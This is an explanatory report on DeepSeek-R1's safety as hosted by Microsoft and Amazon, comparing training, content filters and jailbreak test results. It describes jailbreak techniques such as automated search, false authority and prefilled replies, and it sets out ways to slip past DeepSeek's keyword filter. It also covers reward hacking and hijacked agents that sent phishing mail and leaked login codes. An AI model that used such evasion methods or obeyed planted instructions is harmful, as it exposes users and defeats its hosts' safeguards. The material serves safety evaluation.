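# DeepSeek-R1 on cloud platforms: content filters, guardrails and Microsoft's post-trained version

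## DeepSeek-R1, its hosts and the two places where safety can sit

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model for problems that take many steps to solve, such as competition mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, according to the news list on its developer site (DeepSeek, 2026). Anyone may download the model and run it. Within about ten days, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their cloud platforms, although outside testers found it easy to get harmful instructions from it. Both companies put safety software around the model or offered such software to their customers. Microsoft later retrained the model itself and named the new version MAI-DS-R1.

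### What a download of R1 contains

Anyone who downloads R1 gets its weights, the 671 billion numbers learned in training that make up the model. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained it from an earlier DeepSeek model, V3-Base, whose design uses only 37 billion of the numbers to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). DeepSeek put the files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, R1 carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it with almost no conditions. Other companies could therefore sell access to R1 without DeepSeek's permission.

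Anyone who has the weights has the whole model. A copy in a Microsoft data centre and a copy on a university server perform the same calculation, apart from small numerical differences and random variation in the choice of words. A model of this size needs a server with several data-centre chips, which most firms would rather rent than buy. Amazon also gave them a reason not to rent from DeepSeek, since prompts and answers on Amazon's service do not go to the model's maker.

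Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller "distilled" models that it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They carry R1's name but have different weights, so a safety test of a distilled model is weak evidence about R1.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, R1 writes out its reasoning between two tags before it answers, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The reasoning is ordinary text that software can display, store or hide. This matters for safety because the reasoning can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal.

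### Where safety entered the training

V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books. Such training teaches a model to continue text, and its readiness to refuse requests comes mostly from later training, which for R1 had four stages. Guo and colleagues first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then applied reinforcement learning. Next they trained it on a larger set of examples that included writing and general questions, and they finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which added an explicit reward for safety.

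In reinforcement learning of this kind the model produces a group of responses to the same question, a program scores each response, and training shifts the weights towards the responses that did better than the rest of their group. The size of the shift depends on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

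Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Mathematics and code are easy to score because a program can compare the result with a known answer or run the code against tests. No such check can determine whether a reply about household chemicals is dangerous, so DeepSeek trained a second model, the safety reward model, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under the company's guidelines. This model supplied the main part of the reward for questions from the safety set.

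Guo and colleagues' safety reward model scored the reasoning text together with the final answer, while their helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer. DeepSeek thus treated the reasoning as potentially harmful in itself and tried to make it safer through training.

The second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the rewards for safety and helpfulness applied only in the last 400. The developers kept this part short because longer training against a reward model led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without getting better at what the scores are meant to measure. They had 12,000 questions on harmlessness, 66,000 on helpfulness and many reasoning problems. If the second round used 32 questions per step, as the first did, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions of all kinds, so R1 probably trained on only a fraction of the safety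 questions.

Short training can still be effective, so the number of steps alone does not show how safe the result was. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rate the safety of the model on its own as "moderate", about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They add that jailbreaks can extract plans for making explosives, that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable, and that further training of a public model can damage its protections. They raise the rating to "superior" when the same weights run with DeepSeek's risk control system, an external filter on the company's own R1 service.

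### One request through a hosted deployment

Suppose a company has built a customer-service assistant on hosted R1, and somebody types in a request for bomb-making instructions. In a deployment with filters at both ends, the request travels like this:

prompt → input filter → model → reasoning text → answer → output filter → user

The input filter checks the prompt first. A content filter is a classifier, a program (usually a small model) that labels text as harmful or harmless and blocks whatever exceeds a set severity. If it blocks the prompt, the host returns a stock message and R1 never runs. Some filters are cruder. AWS demonstrated Amazon's version with a rule against the word "politics", and the service blocked a prompt that contained it. Amazon calls a set of such rules and classifiers a guardrail, and the customer decides what goes into it.

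A prompt that passes the input filter reaches the model, and safety then depends on the weights until the answer is finished. R1 generates its reasoning text one token at a time, followed by the answer. It may refuse, comply, or work out the dangerous details in the reasoning text and decline only in the answer. The 400 steps of safety training affect only this stage.

The output filter then checks what R1 has produced. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, the catalogue entry for a later version of R1, says that on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a default set of classifiers checks both prompts and completions. Microsoft also warns there that the reasoning text may be more harmful than the final answer, and suggests that customers consider hiding it from their users. Hiding the reasoning does not change what the model produces.

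Both filters, the severity limits and any code that hides harmful reasoning text belong to the wrapper, which is all the safety software around the model that someone can change or remove without changing the weights. A customer can change the wrapper in minutes on a settings page, and two customers of one host can have different wrappers around the same model. Changing the weights takes post-training, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples or rewards. Anyone who downloads the post-trained model gets the changed weights but not the wrapper, which stays on the host's servers.

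Users can't easily tell the layers apart. The bomb-making request can fail because the input filter blocked the prompt, R1 refused, or the output filter caught the answer, and in each case the user gets no instructions. Testing the finished assistant measures only the combined effect. To find out what each layer contributes, a tester has to run the same weights with and without the wrapper.

### How testers count failures

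A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Testers usually measure a model's resistance by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. A lower ASR is safer. If 100 of 400 requests get harmful answers, the ASR is 25%.

Many tests of R1 take their requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400. The set includes requests for copyrighted text as well as dangerous instructions, so part of a high attack success rate (ASR) can come from reproducing song lyrics. The ASR also depends on the method of attack, the number of attempts per request and the judge used to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Two published figures for R1 can differ for any of these reasons, even if the hosts' filters are the same.

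### Who offered R1, and when

Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, the part of its cloud where developers choose a model, in late January 2025. According to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, R1 joined more than 1,800 other models, had passed a safety review, and came with a default content filter that customers could opt out of. Developers could also use R1 through GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site.

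Amazon followed on 30 January, offering R1 through the Marketplace and Custom Model Import features of Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models. Thousands of customers had deployed R1 in these ways by 10 March, when Amazon added a "serverless" version, which runs on machines that Amazon manages, so customers only send requests. The launch notice, AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), describes Amazon as the first cloud provider with a fully managed, generally available R1. Azure had offered a serverless R1 since January, so the claim presumably depends on the words "generally available". Amazon strongly recommended using a guardrail with R1 but left customers to create one.

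Until April, both hosts sold DeepSeek's weights unmodified. That month, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its post-trained version, which GitHub (2025) announced for its own model service on 17 April. DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Moneypenny (2025) introduced it to Microsoft's customers on 6 June, again with a default filter, and mentioned that researchers had scored it below other models on safety and jailbreak tests, about level with the first R1.

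At the end of 2026, Azure sells DeepSeek's V3.2 and several models from the newer V4 family, up to V4.1 Flash on Microsoft's price page. Bedrock offers V3.2 and keeps R1 and V3.1 available only to existing customers until 30 March 2027, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Microsoft retired MAI-DS-R1 from Azure on 27 February 2026, according to its list of retired models, and scheduled the original R1 for retirement on 13 August. These dates apply only to the hosted models. A copy of R1 downloaded in January 2025 still works, and it never had Azure's filter or an Amazon guardrail.

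### Where is the safety?

Three hypothetical users run the original R1: a bank that rents it on Azure with the default filter, a start-up that calls it on Bedrock without a guardrail, and a hobbyist who runs the downloaded files. All three use the same 671 billion parameters, but a request for bomb-making instructions might fail at the bank and succeed with the other two. That difference would come from Azure's filter, not from the model's weights.

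The difference between the bank and the hobbyist has to come from the wrapper, because the model is the same. Measurements are needed to show how large that difference is and how much resistance R1 has on its own, and therefore who is still protected when a customer opts out of a filter or moves the model files elsewhere. A fourth user, running MAI-DS-R1, has some protection in the weights themselves, which survives a download. That protection lasts until somebody trains the model again, a weakness Guo and colleagues had pointed out in R1 itself.

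## How R1 behaves under attack without added protection

A downloaded copy of R1 runs without a separate content filter, so only the model's own training leads it to refuse harmful requests. The best-known test of those refusals was published on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1, and it answered every one.

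### The Cisco test

Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They and their university colleagues randomly chose 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and used software to search for a wording of each that R1 would answer. Some press accounts confused these requests with the jailbreaks the software was looking for. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described them as 50 common jailbreak prompts.

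Cisco did not publish the search algorithm with the results, but presented it as an advance on the team's earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In that method, one language model writes several disguised versions of a request. A second model discards the weak ones and scores the target's replies, and the next round starts from the best versions. A request counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) if any version works, however many attempts it takes.

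The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so a successful attack can be repeated. Software separated refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under $1 per request.

Cisco ran the same search against five other models. The percentages below come from its chart, and the counts and intervals follow from them.

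| Model | Successes out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

News sites misreported some of these scores. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* lists 26% for Claude, but that is o1-preview's score. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, which reprinted the chart, lists 26% for o1 and 36% for Claude, consistent with the range of 36% to 96% for the other rivals in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*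 attributes GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist.

Fifty requests make a small sample, but 50 successes out of 50 still rule out a good deal. If the search works on a share p of all HarmBench requests, the probability of 50 successes in a row is p^50. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

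The attack's true success rate is probably above 93%, although it could have failed on about 28 of the 400 requests. This estimate accounts only for chance in which requests were selected. A weaker attack might have succeeded much less often.

The sample is too small to show a difference between R1 and Llama. Two of the 100 requests sent to the two models failed, and if failures were random, both would occur with the same model about half the time. The gap of 37 requests between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

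Cisco's post does not list the 50 requests or say where R1 ran. If a host's filter was active, it blocked none of the requests. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, since it uses the post to recommend third-party guardrails and mentions its own AI Defense product. Other testers have since found much the same weakness.

### Attacks by other testers

The security firm AppSOC reported that its jailbreaks succeeded against R1 in 91% of tests and that its requests for malware succeeded in 93%, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*.

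In a larger evaluation published on 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95 to 100% for the DeepSeek models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. The DeepSeek range does not quite include NIST's 94%, but the gap between the two groups is similar.

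CAISI also measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email account. CAISI explains that in a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming message or a web page. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here. The user's prompt is harmless, so a filter that checks only that prompt would not detect the attack.

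Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents on the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

DeepSeek's later models are also vulnerable to attack. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but their attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in each domain.

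Three simple kinds of attack worked against V4-Pro. The first, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the earlier V3.2, took about 15 minutes of effort, needed no changes and worked every time. The second relied on a false claim of authority and took 45 minutes to develop. The third supplied the opening of the model's own reply and took two and a half hours. The second and third each worked 99.6% of the time. V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

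Struppek and colleagues accessed V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, so any filter DeepSeek had there failed too. Their test is weak evidence about the weights of R1, which is more than a year older, but good evidence that a model can have a perfect record on direct requests and still have almost no resistance to attack.

### Requests without a jailbreak search

Two teams asked DeepSeek's models large sets of risky questions without searching for a jailbreak, and both got much lower rates of harmful answers.

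In late January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini with 1,260 prompts each (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A program wrote three prompts for every combination of 14 subjects, six styles (slang, misspelling, role-play and so on) and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, classified the answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain, and the researchers then read every answer marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). They did not check the answers marked safe, so both counts may be low.

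The paper's title is misleading about which DeepSeek model the researchers tested. They used the distilled version with 70 billion parameters because their single graphics card could not hold the full R1. The test is still useful for comparing kinds of prompt. Technical language and role-play drew the most unsafe answers, while slang and uncommon dialects together accounted for only 8% of them. The choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

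In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), a team at the telecoms company China Unicom, tested the full R1 model with risky questions in Chinese, based on the categories in a government safety standard. R1 refused 67.6% of the questions overall, but only 32% of those about discrimination. The team measured a harm rate of 0% for R1's answers.

### Why the published rates differ

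The developers' own test, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, falls between these results. When the model ran without its external filter, 25.2% of its answers to direct questions were unsafe, compared with 85.9% under jailbreaks.

| Source | Model | Kind of request | Unsafe answers or successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1 | Direct, in Chinese | 0% |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Distilled R1, 70B | Varied styles, no search | 12% |
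| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 | Direct | 25% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 | Ready-made jailbreaks | 86% |
| HotHardware (AppSOC's test) | R1 | Jailbreaks | 91% |
| NIST | R1-0528 | Common jailbreak | 94% |
| Cisco | R1 | Automated search | 100% |

Most of the spread in R1's unsafe rates comes from whether the tester attacked the model or simply asked. DeepSeek's researchers randomly paired their original safety questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232, keeping the model and the style of grading the same. The unsafe rate rose from 25% to 86%. The lower figure is closer to what R1 does when somebody careless or curious asks for something dangerous, and the higher figure is closer to what it does for somebody who has looked up a jailbreak.

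The number of attempts matters almost as much. Suppose that each attempt on a request has the same probability q of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 25%, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 94%. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may fail however they are worded, and a search program uses failed attempts to improve later ones. The formula still shows how a modest success rate per attempt can become a rate near 100% for a search, so Cisco's 100% and DeepSeek's 86% could easily be results for the same weights.

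Closed models' results vary in similar ways. In a May 2026 comparison of 15 closed models, Cisco got harmful answers from GPT-5.4 on 2.7% of single attempts and in 24.7% of conversations where the attacker kept trying. Amazon's Nova models did better in long conversations than on single attempts. Turning on reasoning mode in one version of xAI's Grok lowered the attack success rate in conversations by 45 percentage points. A published rate therefore describes a model in a particular configuration.

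The studies also grade answers differently. Cisco counted any affirmative answer as a successful attack, whether or not it was correct or useful. At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues report a harm rate of zero for R1, yet they print an exchange in which it suggests ways to bring about age discrimination. Arrieta and colleagues overruled their automatic judge on 13 of the 161 answers from the distilled R1 that it had labeled unsafe, and they point out that a team from another culture might have judged answers about civilian gun use differently. HarmBench uses a trained classifier to grade most items and compares the copyright items with the original text, as Wu, Li and Ni (2025) describe in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*.

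Copyright requests make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and can distort a middling score. A model with an overall attack success rate of 40% may have reproduced every song and book passage and answered only 20% of the other requests, or it may have reproduced none and answered 53% of the others. R1's rate in Cisco's sample was 100%, so it complied with every dangerous request there, whatever their share of the sample.

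*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites papers on these difficulties, including one on why success rates cannot be compared without a shared description of the attacker and another on why testers should report a distribution of rates instead of one number. A fair test of a host's filter therefore has to keep the weights, requests, attack and grader the same. Microsoft's figures for R1 and MAI-DS-R1 at least use the same benchmark, HarmBench.

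### Did the closed models have an unfair advantage?

A company that sells a closed model lets testers reach it only through its own service, where it can filter prompts and answers. Testers of R1 can run the weights without a filter. Anyone who compares R1 with a closed model may therefore be comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered one, and may credit the closed model's weights with protection that came from a filter.

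Cisco attributes o1's better result to its "model guardrails" without saying whether these are in the weights. DeepSeek's researchers believe that o1 relies heavily on an external filter and that this explains its high overall rejection rate of 87.3%. They have an interest in that explanation, but the test of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, supports a similar one. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before o3-mini received them, and Arrieta and colleagues counted every rejection as safe.

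o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 695 prompts that got through the filter, or 2.2%. This is far below the distilled R1's 12%, but the filter had presumably removed the most blatant prompts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how o3-mini would have answered them. Earlier work allows a cleaner comparison, because the team had put the same prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-4 before OpenAI's service blocked prompts in this way. The automatic judge flagged 79 answers from GPT-4o, 59 from GPT-4 and 161 from the distilled R1. Without the filter, DeepSeek's model did about two to three times as badly as OpenAI's models, compared with ten times as badly as o3-mini with the filter.

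The government's comparison has the same asymmetry. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights, which is possible for DeepSeek's models but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI describes its practice in a later evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the safety tests, it ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards on, to match what the public gets, and the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers without any, to match what someone hosting them would get. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results.

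Whether this is unfair depends on the question. CAISI's set-up is right for a firm choosing between a closed service and a bare copy of R1, because the firm wants to know how each behaves as delivered. Judging how well DeepSeek trained its weights calls for a different set-up, in which all the models run without a wrapper.

Comparisons with other open models give mixed results. Llama 3.1, whose weights are also public, did about as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. The four American models CAISI tested in 2025 included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released for download. If the 5 to 12% range that Ticong reports includes gpt-oss, at least one open model resisted a common jailbreak far better than R1-0528. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a clearer example of an open model resisting attack. With no wrapper, it refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber requests even under the most effective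 of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

The wrapper therefore probably explains part of the gap between R1 and both o1-preview and Claude in Cisco's table, though no published test shows how much. It does not fully account for R1's 100% attack success rate. GLM-5.2 came out about a year and a half after R1, but its results show that a model's weights can resist much of this kind of attack without added protection.

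### Cheap training or too little safety training

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Those methods were reinforcement learning, "chain-of-thought self-evaluation" (the model checking its own written reasoning) and distillation. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did little safety training.

Distillation cannot have weakened R1 itself, because it produced only the smaller models. A low budget is not a convincing cause either. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B by conventional methods at much greater expense, and Cisco's search still succeeded against it 48 times out of 50. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same inexpensive base model, but on the same jailbroken questions, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% and R1 to 85.9%. The difference must therefore have arisen after their shared early training.

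Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a more plausible cause, because R1 had much more of it than V3. But it could have "compromised" R1's safety only if there was already something to damage. V3-Base had not yet learned to refuse much, and because the explicit safety reward came in the last 400 steps, no later training on mathematics and programming could have weakened its effect. o1-preview also learned to reason through reinforcement learning and had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's table, though the safeguards around it may have helped.

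Zhang and colleagues tested V3 and R1 in Chinese. R1 was worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, with 71.4% correct against V3's 84.2%. When asked risky questions directly, however, R1 refused more often than V3, 67.6% against 59.8%, and its harm rate was slightly lower. These results do not show a general loss of safety between V3 and R1, because if reasoning training had simply reduced R1's safety, refusals should have fallen too.

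DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software products, told *Wired* that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety, a remark repeated in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. This comes close to the simpler explanation, a shortage of safety training. That explanation fits the 400 steps and R1's moderate behaviour on direct questions and collapse under attack, but it remains an inference. Training for long reasoning might also make a model more willing to follow an elaborate false premise. R1 and V3 differ in both reasoning and safety training, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

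An experiment could test whether R1's reasoning is what keeps it from resisting attacks. If further safety training made R1 resistant and left its reasoning intact, the reasoning would be unlikely to be the obstacle. Microsoft's work on MAI-DS-R1 comes close to this experiment, as does DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei made with Zhejiang University. Ticong reports that, according to Huawei, DeepSeek-R1-Safe blocks nearly all common threats.

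The kind of safety training probably matters as much as the amount. V4-Pro refused every direct request, which suggests that DeepSeek had put more work into safety by 2026, yet a jailbreak already in circulation for the previous model worked on it without rewording. Training on plainly worded requests can teach a model to recognise only those. To resist the attacks in these tests, it would also need examples of disguised requests.

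## DeepSeek's own filter: the same weights with and without a wrapper

DeepSeek runs a filter around R1 on its own service, and its researchers tested the model with and without it. The weights and questions were the same in both tests, so the difference in results comes from the filter. Under jailbreaks, the filter cut the share of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly by replacing them with refusals. The filter also has weaknesses that DeepSeek barely tested.

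### How the filter works

DeepSeek's researchers describe the risk control system in the safety report appended to *DeepSeek-R1*. Each exchange goes through it in this order:

query → R1's answer → keyword check on the query → review by DeepSeek-V3 → answer stays or disappears

After R1 answers, software compares the user's query with a list of words that are common in risky conversations. If nothing matches, the service keeps the answer. If a listed word appears, the software inserts the query and the answer into a long instruction and sends it all to V3, DeepSeek's general chat model. The service then keeps or withdraws the answer based on V3's assessment.

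The instruction gives V3 the role of a content safety manager and sets out eleven standards. V3 has to analyse the answer in writing, then list the numbers of the standards the answer breaches, or −1 if there are none. Several standards cover content that almost any host would want to block, such as advice on making weapons or drugs, hacking, fraud and self-harm. Another covers jailbreaks and requires V3 to check whether role-play or leading questions have drawn out an unsafe answer. Adding a disclaimer does not make such an answer acceptable.

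Other standards are much broader. They prohibit answers that predict an earthquake in the next six months, offer to send an email on the user's behalf, or explain how to get around network restrictions. Answers must also follow "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which in China include political censorship.

V3 is as large as R1, so using it to review every conversation would take a lot of compute. The keyword check takes very little, and is presumably there so that most conversations can skip the V3 review.

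### Where a harmful answer can get through

The filter catches an unsafe answer only if the keyword check flags the query and V3 then finds a breach:

share of unsafe answers withdrawn = share flagged × share of flagged answers that V3 finds in breach

If each step worked 80% of the time, the filter would withdraw 64% of unsafe answers and miss the other 36%.

A man who asks how to find out where his former girlfriend has moved is asking a dangerous question, but it may not contain any word from the list. In that case, V3 doesn't review the exchange, even if R1 explains how to track her down. Slang, misspellings and follow-ups such as "what comes after that?" can also avoid a match. Because the software checks the query and not the answer, it also misses harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. False matches do less damage at this stage. A student who asks how the atomic bomb changed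 the Second World War may trigger a review, but V3 can let the answer stand.

V3 can misjudge what it reviews. Jailbreaks also work on V3, though less often than on R1, and the material it reviews includes the jailbreak's text. Checking an answer against written rules is probably easier than resisting the request, so jailbreaks may succeed less often when V3 is the reviewer. The researchers do not report how often V3 errs, or whether it reads R1's reasoning text or only its final answer.

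A filter can correctly flag an answer but remove it only after the user has seen it. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked R1 about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek's app started typing out an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and showed a stock apology. Anyone recording the screen would have kept the text. Instructions for a weapon would presumably appear and vanish in the same way. A service can prevent this by holding back each answer until the review is finished, but users then wait longer.

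In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an answer reaches the user's computer before the service blocks it. In March 2025 they put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They asked each version five times and recorded the traffic between the services and their computer. DeepSeek's website, which was running V3 in this test, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. About 62% of its blocks came after the model had begun to answer, and on average the computer had received nearly the whole answer before these blocks.

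They also found blocks that DeepSeek's researchers do not describe. The website refused some questions before the model had written anything, and it refused the same ones in all five runs. Each contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block by itself, which is consistent with a keyword list. Blocks during the answer were much less regular, and only nine of the questions put to DeepSeek had their answers blocked every time. The model words its answer differently on each run, so a filter that examines the answer is applied to different text.

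### The tests with the filter on and off

For their main test, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 risky topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups. An answer was "safe" if it dealt with the question and warned about the risks, and "unsafe" if it broke the safety standards. A "rejection" was either a refusal by the model or a stock message from the filter. The researchers preferred safe answers to rejections because a safe answer can explain the danger.

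The jailbreak test combined these questions with the 2,232 jailbreak templates. The researchers also ran HarmBench and translated their own questions into 50 languages. They ran the same tests on V3, with the same filter.

| Test | Measure | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 plain questions | Unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| 1,120 plain questions | Rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
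| Questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Questions with jailbreaks | Rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |
| HarmBench | Safety score | 35.0 | 89.3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| HarmBench, reasoning hidden | Safety score | 58.0 | 96.3 | – | – |
| 50 languages | Safety score | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.3% | 86.5% |

In the jailbreak tests without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. The filter reduced the difference to two percentage points. Someone who had tested only DeepSeek's finished service would have had little reason to suspect that R1's weights were so much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3's.

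R1 alone scored 35.0 on HarmBench, where higher is better. The researchers attribute the low score to copyright, since R1 readily writes out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", but copyright can only be part of the explanation. If they used all 400 requests, R1 failed on 260 of them, and at least 160 of those had nothing to do with copyright.

Without the filter, hiding R1's reasoning text raised its score by 23 points. This means that in roughly 92 of 400 cases, R1 wrote something harmful while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The filter reduced the gap to seven points, or about 28 cases, so the filter still missed some harmful reasoning.

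The 50-language test used 9,330 questions and a more forgiving scale. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. A service that refused every question would therefore score 80%, which is better than R1 managed without its filter. Filtered R1 scored 85.9%, close to the 88.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The same number happens to be R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks.)

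On this scale, R1's Chinese and English results are about 74% without the filter and 86% with it, almost the same as its results in 50 languages. The keyword list therefore probably covers more than Chinese and English, although the researchers do not say which languages it includes.

### Why filtered R1 did better under jailbreaks

Without DeepSeek's filter, every model in the comparison gave more unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to plain ones. With the filter, R1's unsafe rate fell from 8.5% on plain questions to 4.3% on jailbroken ones, and V3's fell from 5.3% to 2.3%.

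The likely reason is that the wording of a jailbreak triggers the keyword check. This is an inference, because DeepSeek has not published the keyword list or the number of conversations it flagged. Jailbreak templates tend to be long and to mention rules, crimes and restrictions explicitly, so they probably contain listed keywords, while a plain question about deceiving a relative may contain none.

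The figures fit this explanation. The filter withdrew about 95% of R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks, so the keyword check must have flagged at least that share. On plain questions the filter withdrew about two thirds, and some of the rest had probably never reached V3.

However, suspicious wording alone does not seem to get an answer withdrawn. V3 faced jailbreaks from the same collection behind the same filter, but the service rejected only 46.5% of its conversations, compared with 87.3% of R1's. V3 answered 54.7% of the jailbroken questions safely before filtering, and 51.2% still got safe answers with the filter on. The jailbreak wording apparently triggers a review, and the service then decides whether to withdraw the answer based on what it says.

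Two other things may have contributed. A jailbroken model often complies in full, and a complete set of criminal instructions is easier to recognise than a mildly prejudiced remark. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's grading instructions for the jailbreak test to make it check more closely for manipulation, so the 8.5% and the 4.3% were graded slightly differently.

If the explanation is right, the 4.3% applies to attackers who use ready-made jailbreaks with conspicuous wording. An attacker who disguised the same request in everyday language might avoid the review, leaving R1's own training as the only safeguard.

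### The cost in refusals

The filter cannot rewrite a bad answer. It can only remove it, so every improvement in safety adds to the refusals, and some of the answers it removes are harmless. The percentages for each category make it possible to work out how many:

| Category | Questions | Unsafe, filter off → on | Rejected, filter off → on | Safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 320 | 63 → 29 | 12 → 55 | 9 |
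| Illegal behaviour | 440 | 127 → 29 | 38 → 172 | 36 |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 65 → 26 | 12 → 58 | 7 |
| Ethical issues | 160 | 27 → 11 | 1 → 21 | 4 |
| All | 1,120 | 282 → 95 | 63 → 306 | 56 |

With the filter, unsafe answers fell by 187, but rejections rose by 243. The other 56 rejections replaced answers that GPT-4o had graded as safe, so nearly a quarter of the answers the filter removed were acceptable. This assumes that the researchers graded the same answers both times. If R1 answered again for the second test, chance accounts for some of the difference.

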